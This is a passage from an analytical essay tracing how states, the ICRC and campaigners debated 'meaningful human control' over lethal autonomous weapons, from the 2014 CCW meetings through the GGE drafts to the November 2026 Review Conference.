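In 2016 the Netherlands announced that it would not support deploying weapons that lack meaningful human control. But according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2016), it rejected a moratorium and considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. A government could thus accept the phrase as national policy without wanting a treaty.

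### Why some states resisted

In 2014 only India and the United States seemed hesitant to endorse the phrase, according to Wareham. American delegates objected to the idea that a weapon makes decisions. In their view, humans set the criteria and the machine matches what it senses against them. This fairly describes a sensor-fused shell, but it does not settle how many strikes a person may authorise by setting the criteria once.

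The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", its own directive's wording, at all three meetings. The U.S. Delegation's *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (April 2016) noted that many delegations and experts found "meaningful human control" subjective and therefore hard to understand, and said the United States shared this concern. The same complaint applies to "appropriate", so it does not explain the American preference. A more likely reason is that the directive's wording already bound the Pentagon, whereas a requirement of control over each attack could have restricted weapons the directive allows.

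Israel also preferred "judgment". It argued that people already exercise appropriate judgment when they design, test and deploy a weapon, and that a separate requirement of meaningful control was therefore unnecessary. This position is close to that of Crootof's State Z, which holds that programming supplies all the control needed.

Two of the experts invited in 2014 gave other reasons to doubt the standard. Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, warned that meaningful human control could call many existing weapons into question. Scharre thought the phrase assumed an idealised world. He said that 23 countries were developing armed drones, and that programmers were already writing software for when communications fail or events move too fast for a human. This is a practical difficulty for the standard, but it also supports Article 36's view that states should agree on limits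 before such software becomes normal.

According to Wareham's summary, the United Kingdom said in 2014 that it was committed to meaningful human control over all weapons. Yet in 2016 it opposed a pre-emptive ban because "it is too soon to ban something we cannot define". It also saw no need for a ban as long as weapons reviews ensured that a weapon could be used lawfully. Article 36 complained that the United Kingdom had given no substantive reason for claiming that new law was unnecessary.

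The British position is consistent if existing law already requires the control that Britain promises. Moyes argued that the law does require a human to judge each attack. But he also thought governments could weaken this rule by stretching the meaning of "attack", and a British promise to follow existing law does not address that.

Just Security reports that many other states at the 2014 meeting also saw weapons reviews as a fruitful subject for further discussion. Reviews appeal to a government that worries about autonomous weapons but doesn't want outsiders to restrict its own.

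### How UNIDIR, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC used the phrase

UNIDIR regarded meaningful human control as a way to approach the discussion and said it was "not a solution" to the technical, legal and moral questions. It compared the phrase with two other starting points, one of which was to ask how predictably a weapon complies with humanitarian law. Engineers could in theory test this before deployment, but a weapon can predictably follow a bad rule. UNIDIR's example was software that classifies all males between 15 and 45 as combatants.

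The other starting point was human intent, the idea that no machine should kill unless a person meant it to. This left open whether a designer's or programmer's intent was enough, or whether it had to be the commander's. UNIDIR concluded that meaningful human control was broad enough to include both predictability and intent. Its judgement is useful but not fully independent, since Moyes took part in UNIDIR's May 2014 meeting on the subject.

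UNIDIR also saw a problem with limits on duration. If a weapon must stop after two hours, an army could let it reactivate automatically for another two. Such a limit would do little unless a human had to make a new decision before the weapon started again.

In their memorandum for the 2016 meeting, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic wrote that humans should control individual attacks and "not simply overall operations", and that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee this. They argued that such control would protect human dignity, help armies obey the law and make it possible to hold a commander liable.

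They also looked for precedents. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them.

Both treaties show that states have distinguished between weapons according to human control. But the 1907 rule allowed a mine that nobody controlled to drift for up to an hour, which is closer to the limits on duration that Roff and Moyes want than to a complete ban.

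The campaign thought this difference unimportant. Wareham wrote in 2015 that a ban is a negative obligation and a duty of meaningful control is a positive one, "but the result is the same". The result is the same only if the ban covers exactly the weapons that lack meaningful control. A ban on every weapon that selects its own targets would also prohibit a sensor-fused shell fired over a small, well-observed field, even though a duty of control might allow it.

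The ICRC started from the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. At the 2014 meeting it suggested studying existing weapons with autonomy in these functions to see how people control them in practice. In its paper for the third meeting, the ICRC (2016) divided a weapon's life into development, deployment and operation. Humans clearly exercise control when they build a weapon and when they activate it. The question is whether that control is enough if they have little or none while the weapon selects and attacks its targets.

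The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons covers both missile defence systems and encapsulated torpedoes, but the torpedoes depend much more on decisions that people made earlier. The crew of a missile defence system has tested it and switched it on, and can switch it off again. An encapsulated torpedo may wait underwater for a long time before attacking a ship by itself, and is hard to communicate with.

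The ICRC held that the rules on attacks already require a certain level of human control. But it left open whether a person must judge each attack or may instead program the weapon and decide to deploy it in a particular context. It therefore agreed with Article 36 on the question to discuss but did not adopt Article 36's answer.

### Moyes's working definition

Delegates at the third meeting spent 12 April 2016 discussing a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems. Many of the governments' proposals described a machine. France described a weapon that moves without human help, selects and engages targets, adapts to its surroundings and is not entirely predictable. Under the United Kingdom's definition, the system had to be capable of "understanding, interpreting and applying" a commander's higher-level intent. At least sixteen states said at the meeting that lethal autonomous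 weapons did not exist yet.

Moyes proposed a different kind of definition that afternoon. In his background paper for Article 36, he suggested using the term for weapons that have some autonomous functions but operate "without the necessary forms of human control". The first half of this definition covers a broad class of weapons, many of which may be acceptable, and the second half narrows it to those that are unacceptable because of their design or use.

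Moyes's definition would have changed how governments had to discuss a weapon like the Harpy. The Harpy does not understand a commander's intent, so it falls outside the British definition, and a government that owned it could say that the talks had nothing to do with its weapon. Under Moyes's definition, that answer would not be enough, because the Harpy clearly has elements of autonomy. The government would have to explain what its crew knows about the search area, how long the weapon may circle and whether anyone can call it off. Other delegations might find the explanation insufficient, but they would then be arguing about what a commander has to know and do instead of how intelligent the machine is.

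Under the definition, states that said autonomous weapons did not exist would also have had to give reasons. To know that none existed, they would first have had to decide what control was necessary and check whether they had it over their own weapons.

Some governments already used meaningful human control to describe autonomous weapons. In 2014 Norway described them as systems that attack "without any meaningful human control". At the 2016 meeting Poland preferred to define them in terms of such control, and Japan said they would lack it in their critical functions.

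Because the definition depends partly on how someone uses a weapon, the same Harpy could be acceptable in one attack and a lethal autonomous weapon in the next. This makes sense for a rule about attacks but is awkward for the ban on development and production that Human Rights Watch wanted, because manufacturers cannot know where a commander will send the weapon. A treaty based on Moyes's definition could ban the production of weapons that nobody could ever control sufficiently, but would have to regulate the use of the others.

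### Does the definition contain the prohibition?

One objection to Moyes's definition is that it settles in advance what the talks were supposed to discuss. If a lethal autonomous weapon is one that lacks the necessary control, hardly anyone can defend it, because "necessary" already implies that the control should have been there. India complained at the meeting that the definitions on offer were "self-serving" and were meant to "prohibit or whitewash" these weapons. Switzerland wanted a working definition that did not yet separate acceptable from unacceptable systems.

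The objection is correct about the wording. Moyes wrote openly that the definition should rest on recognizing that systems without the required control are unacceptable. A government that accepted the definition would have conceded, before any negotiation on the point, that some human control is required.

But this concession is small, because the definition doesn't specify which forms of control are necessary. Israel could have accepted the definition and still maintained that careful design, testing and deployment provide every necessary form.

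Other definitions also favoured one side. The British definition covered only very advanced machines, so even a complete ban on them would not have affected any existing weapon. Article 36 called this concept "narrow and futuristic".

The ICRC had a better way to separate the definition of an autonomous weapon from the question of human control. It defined the weapon neutrally, as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention, and then asked what human control the law and ethics require. A government could accept this definition without admitting that anything was wrong with its weapons, and the debate would still turn to human duties. The ICRC also thought that defining the problematic weapons and working out the parameters of control might eventually lead to the same result.

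The neutral definition created a diplomatic problem, however, because it includes weapons that armies already use. The U.S. delegation objected to definitions broad enough to cover existing and more rudimentary computer-enabled weapons, which it said were not the subject of the talks. Moyes could reply that his definition gives the alarming name only to the weapons that deserve it. This is an advantage, but it probably would not have persuaded a government worried about where others would draw the line.

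Gro Nystuen, one of the invited experts, told the delegates that states usually agree on the definition of a weapon at the end of treaty negotiations. The delegates therefore did not need to settle the definition that week.

### The recommendation of April 2016

According to Wareham, 94 countries attended the third meeting: 82 parties to the CCW, one signatory and 11 states that had not signed. The meeting ended on 15 April with an agreed recommendation that the Review Conference in December "may decide to establish" a more formal body, an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts, which would look for "possible recommendations on options". By then, fourteen states supported a pre-emptive ban, but the recommendation did not commit any state to negotiating one.

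The delegates left the working definition to the new group, along with the question of how humanitarian law applies to such weapons. They also agreed that views on "appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force" were critically important. The chair, the German ambassador Michael Biontino, called this a "rapprochement" between meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment.

The compromise kept the American adjective "appropriate" but replaced "control" and "judgment" with "involvement", a weaker word because even a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is involved in the attack. The text also called views on human involvement important without requiring any particular involvement. The governments agreed that the human role needed further discussion, but not on whether a person must judge each attack or whether this would require new law.

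## What became of the standard in the negotiations of 2017 to 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts held its first session in November 2017. Over the next nine years, governments came to agree that people must exercise judgment and control over the use of autonomous weapons, and that states should limit where, for how long and against what these weapons operate. But the group's December 2025 draft contains neither the word "meaningful" nor a duty to judge each attack.

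### From "interaction" to limits

In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. They affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They describe the human role as "human-machine interaction", which may take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life. This phrase requires as little as "involvement", the word delegates had chosen in 2016, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on also interacts with a machine. The principles set no limits on area, duration or type of target.

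In May 2021 the ICRC went much further than it had five years earlier, when it left open whether a person must judge each attack. It recommended that states prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict all others. The restrictions would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, and would require human supervision. The limits on duration, area and scale were meant partly to enable human judgment and control in relation to a specific attack. This is very close to Roff and Moyes's standard, and they give the same reason for such limits.

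Other proposals also combined a ban on some systems with rules for the rest. In 2022 a group of European states that included France and Germany wanted to ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. Their ban would cover little more than the roaming weapon that Article 36 had described in 2013, which no state was likely to defend. Almost all of the proposal's effect would therefore depend on its rules for the other weapons. Stop Killer Robots wants a broader ban, which according to Anews would cover weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control.

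In its May 2023 report, the expert group concluded that states should limit the types of targets a system can engage and the duration and scope of its operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Seven years after Roff and Moyes's paper, governments that disagreed on most other issues had accepted that a system's operations should be limited in time and space, but not that a person must judge each attack within those limits.

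### The chair's drafts

Later in 2023 the parties told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft in 2024 and revised it repeatedly as delegations commented. The group met formally for 30 days over three years.

In 2025 the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" entered the draft. It gives both sides some of their own wording by combining the American "judgment" and "appropriate" with Article 36's "control". But Moyes had preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" in 2016 because "appropriate" depends on context, and the new phrase makes that dependence explicit. There is a good reason to consider context, since a weapon over the open sea needs less supervision than the same weapon over a town. However, a commander could also cite jamming or a shortage of staff as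 the context that makes very little control appropriate.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegates whether the phrase acknowledged that people can sometimes exercise control more indirectly, for instance before a system selects and engages a target. Schmitt and Thurnher would say yes, because they think a commander can make the necessary judgments when she sets a weapon's limits. Roff and Moyes could also say yes for a short attack on a field the commander has just observed, but not for a week's search of a province.

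The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 lists measures by which states "should" ensure this judgment and control. One is to limit the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. Another is to confine the weapon to "a defined perimeter" and to military objects.

The limit on engagements is a useful addition to the 2016 papers, which concentrate on area and duration. A weapon with thirty warheads can make more attacks than a weapon with one, even if both search the same valley for the same hour.

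Even so, a commander could set all these limits and still fail Roff and Moyes's standard. The commander who released loitering weapons against an armoured division's fuel tankers had restricted them to one type of target, one province and three days. Adding a limit of twenty engagements would have completed the draft's list, but one of the weapons would still have struck the tanker in the crowded market street. The draft also requires that the people responsible be able to "adequately" anticipate and control the weapon's effects. She had anticipated twelve civilian deaths in total, and twelve people died. It is unclear from the draft whether an accurate total is adequate when she knew nothing about the street.

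### Comparison with the 2016 papers

The table compares the main demands in Roff and Moyes's joint paper and Moyes's background paper with the December 2025 draft.

| Demand in 2016 | December 2025 draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only people have duties under the law | Humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines" | Kept |
| Human control must be "meaningful" | Compliance with the law needs "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Reworded |
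| A human judges each individual attack | A human assesses legal obligations, in particular as regards the effects of the weapon's critical functions | Duty for each attack dropped |
| Limits on area and duration | States should limit area and duration, and also target types and the number of engagements | Kept and extended |
| Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | States should test weapons and ensure that commanders and operators understand what they can and cannot do | Reworded |
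| Accurate information about the target and its surroundings | Those responsible can adequately anticipate the weapon's effects | Reworded and less specific |
| Timely human action and later intervention | People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys or deactivates itself | Weakened |
| Accountability | States must ensure individual accountability and investigate incidents | Kept |

The loss of the duty to judge each attack matters most. The draft prohibits using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects "in attack" as the law requires. This rule is firmer than the list of measures that states only "should" take. But it restates the existing law on indiscriminate attacks, so it is just as unclear about how much one attack can include.

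The draft doesn't define "engagements", which causes a similar problem. If several engagements can belong to one attack, as when a weapon strikes four tanks in an observed field, Moyes could accept the clause. If each engagement is an attack, the clause lets a weapon go from one attack to the next without a human, which the standard forbids.

The words "and/or" weaken the clause on intervention. They allow a military to give its weapon a self-destruct timer, which cannot respond to new information, instead of a way for humans to deactivate it.

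The draft partly reflects Roff's concern about learning systems. Under it, a weapon must not be able to modify its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, for example through learning in real time. This covers a weapon that would widen its own search area or add a new kind of target, but does not exclude one whose target recognition developers trained and froze before deployment. The draft also recommends a new legal review when changes significantly affect a weapon's critical functions or expected effects, much as Article 36 had proposed in 2017.

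The draft is at least as strong on accountability as the 2016 papers. It requires states to set up effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, and it recommends understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias. Governments could agree on these provisions comparatively easily because none forces a military to give up a weapon. For the same reason, the provisions do little to stop a well-trained, fully accountable commander from launching a search that is far too large.

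### The last months of drafting

By July 2026 the chair had turned the elements into a draft report. Commenting on this draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC praised four specific measures, in paragraph 36, to put human judgment and control into practice, and urged states to preserve that detail. The July draft also required a weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which brought it closer than the December text to Roff and Moyes's first element of control.

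But the July draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC wanted this restriction back because other objects can lose their military status before a weapon strikes them. Its example is a civilian bus that carries troops and then returns to civilian use. The restriction would have helped with the bus, but not with the enemy radar that moved into a hospital car park. A radar is military by nature wherever it stands, so somebody still has to know what is around it.

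The ICRC also proposed to prohibit weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The phrase echoes the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the Mine Ban Treaty. The ICRC argued that such weapons would endanger surrendering and wounded soldiers as well as civilians, that police forces might adopt them, and that armed groups might acquire or modify them. None of these reasons depends on the size of the search area, so the ban would add to the standard instead of replacing it. The July draft did not contain this prohibition.

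### The report of 4 September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Under paragraph 25, a system counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if its weapons and other parts, "operating together", can identify, select and attack a target with lethal results without a human operator intervening. Aurel Sari quotes the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) and calls it a mixed success.

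Earlier drafts described the components as "functionally integrated". The chair said that the new wording has the same meaning, but Sari doubts it. In a network, one sensor may find a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and whichever launcher is free may fire. The combination changes from one strike to the next, so it may be impossible to know in advance which devices make up the weapon. This makes legal reviews harder. It also supports Roff and Moyes's choice of the attack as the unit, because an investigator can ask who judged a particular attack even if the devices were combined for only ten seconds.

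In his recorded understanding of paragraph 25, the chair said that a system stays within the characterisation when humans have chosen only a class of targets. This implies that a system may fall outside it when humans have determined a specific group. The new rules might then not apply at all to Moyes's warheads fired at a group of tanks in open country. That would do little harm, since Moyes accepts this attack. But the chair set no maximum size for a group. A commander who identifies one armoured division whose tanks are scattered over a whole country has also determined a group, and Moyes considered that attack beyond sufficient human control.

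One could object that the same warheads can search for a class of targets, and the chair insisted that capability is what matters. On that reading, the characterisation covers them however a commander uses them. The two parts of the chair's explanation are hard to reconcile, and a government will probably choose whichever part suits its weapon.

The wording for the human role also seems to have changed. The December draft had "human judgement and control", but in the United Nations transcript of the final day, Turkey referred to "control and human judgment", and the chair used the same words when he presented the report to the parties a week later. In the new order, "human" clearly qualifies only "judgment", so a government could argue that software that keeps a weapon inside its perimeter supplies the control. That argument would be strained, because the chair described the text as a requirement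 and said that it specifies how such control and judgment are exercised, but the older wording gave less basis for it.

Turkey said that, in its interpretation, these references create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Roff and Moyes's standard does not require constant control either. Turkey also listed paragraphs that contain the word "must". The list did not include paragraph 36, on human judgment and control, though Turkey did not claim that it was complete. Turkey understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. Few people would worry about navigation, but if "self-protection" lets a weapon attack whatever threatens it, a human may have authorised that attack days earlier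 without knowing that it would happen.

Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, gave almost the opposite account. According to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026), she said the decisive point was that the document affirmed the need for substantial human control. She also accused several states, including the United States and Russia, of trying to gradually weaken the text. Crootof predicted this situation ten years earlier with her example of three states that sign the same declaration but interpret it differently.

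Consensus on the report is therefore good evidence that governments accept some human judgment and control, but weak evidence of how much they accept. Its recommendation that the Review Conference endorse the elements was "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the report does not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

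### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026 over 70 countries held this view, 66 of them parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

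The following month, states set out what they wanted from the Review Conference. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that another round of discussion would resolve nothing. The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that could "command broad support", and China wanted one that was "mutually acceptable". Russia was willing to continue the expert group, but only as a forum for discussion. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia called human control an important element of compliance with the law but said that states should decide its specific forms and methods themselves. This position lets Russia support human control without accepting any standard by which another state could judge its attacks.

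A General Assembly committee voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons in October. According to Anews, the ICRC counts 163 states in support and describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The Assembly includes nearly all the world's states and can adopt a resolution by majority, so a few opponents cannot block one. But its resolutions on such matters do not bind states. A call for negotiations also leaves open what the negotiators should agree on, so a state could vote for it without endorsing human control over each attack.

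The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press, which cites Reuters, around 100 countries wanted binding rules relatively soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The conference decides by consensus, so the proposal failed.

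The parties instead gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. This goes further than the old mandate, which referred only to "elements". But Anews reports that the instrument is to deal with the application and implementation of humanitarian law, alongside other possible measures. That description suits governments that think the existing law needs only explanation. A government that wants a new duty to judge each attack will have to argue either that the law already contains this duty or that it belongs among the "other possible measures".

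Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Van Rooijen said the delay put civilians and humanity at risk, and her campaign complained that states had excluded civil society and observers from many of the discussions.

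The two years are more likely to help if the experts settle questions they have so far avoided, such as how large an engagement or a group of targets may be. That will matter more than the word "instrument". The same states will take part, and each can still object.

### The case for relying on existing law

The United States and Russia have argued that existing law is sufficient, according to ThePrint. This position is stronger than campaigners sometimes admit. A commander who launches any weapon without being able to limit its effects already breaks the law. The existing rules depend on what is feasible and excessive in the circumstances, so they can treat a warship at sea differently from a gun in a city, which a fixed limit cannot do. A limit of one square kilometre, for example, would stop a navy from using an autonomous weapon to search empty ocean for an enemy warship.

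Russia also told the parties that autonomous weapons have great advantages for humanitarian law. The claim is plausible in some cases, such as when a guided warhead replaces an artillery barrage on a field. A strict rule will also not restrain the weapons that matter most if military powers reject it.

However, this argument is against rigid limits on area and time, which the drafts since 2024 do not contain. The December draft lets the state decide the size of the perimeter and the number of hours, so a navy could choose a large area at sea and a small one on land. The objection is stronger against the ICRC's two additional rules. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would forbid a searching weapon from attacking civilian lorries carrying the enemy's ammunition, even on a road that the commander has watched all morning. A ban on target profiles of people would outlaw a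 sentry gun on a border where no civilians live. In both cases, an army would need a human to choose the target, which might be slower and expose its own soldiers to more danger. The restrictions could still be justified, but their supporters should acknowledge these disadvantages.

### The case for an agreed threshold

The best argument for new rules is that states cannot tell whether a government complies with a standard that each government defines for itself. Suppose one state lets its weapons search an observed field for ten minutes, and another lets them search a province for three days and strike twenty times. Both report that they used context-appropriate judgment and control. Under the December draft, a critic could complain that the second state's limits were too loose but could not point to any agreed limit that it had exceeded. Roff and Moyes feared in 2016 that states would gradually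 stretch the word "attack". The later texts have added "engagement", "scale" and "group of targets", which a state could stretch in the same way.

States could agree on a threshold without fixing a number of hours. They could require that a person judge each attack on current information about the particular place, and that the weapon stop when this information is no longer good enough. A navy and an infantry company would set very different limits under the same rule, and investigators could compare those limits with what the commander had known. The rule would still contain vague words, but it would exclude the claim that one decision to launch covers whatever the weapon finds over three days.

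A weak agreement could make matters worse, though. If the 2028 instrument lists limits on duration and the number of engagements but omits the duty to judge each attack, a government could argue that states considered and rejected that duty. Roff and Moyes's reading of Additional Protocol I would then be harder to defend than it was in 2016. Supporters of the standard therefore have reason to care at least as much about the instrument's wording as about whether it is binding.

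States that want a stronger text could also negotiate one in another forum. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots named the General Assembly as a possible venue if the CCW's parties could not reach consensus. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 through a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel did not join it. States could adopt a similar treaty requiring a human to judge each attack with an autonomous weapon, even if Russia did not agree. But Russia and China are parties to Additional Protocol I, so their practice would still influence what "attack" means for all its parties.
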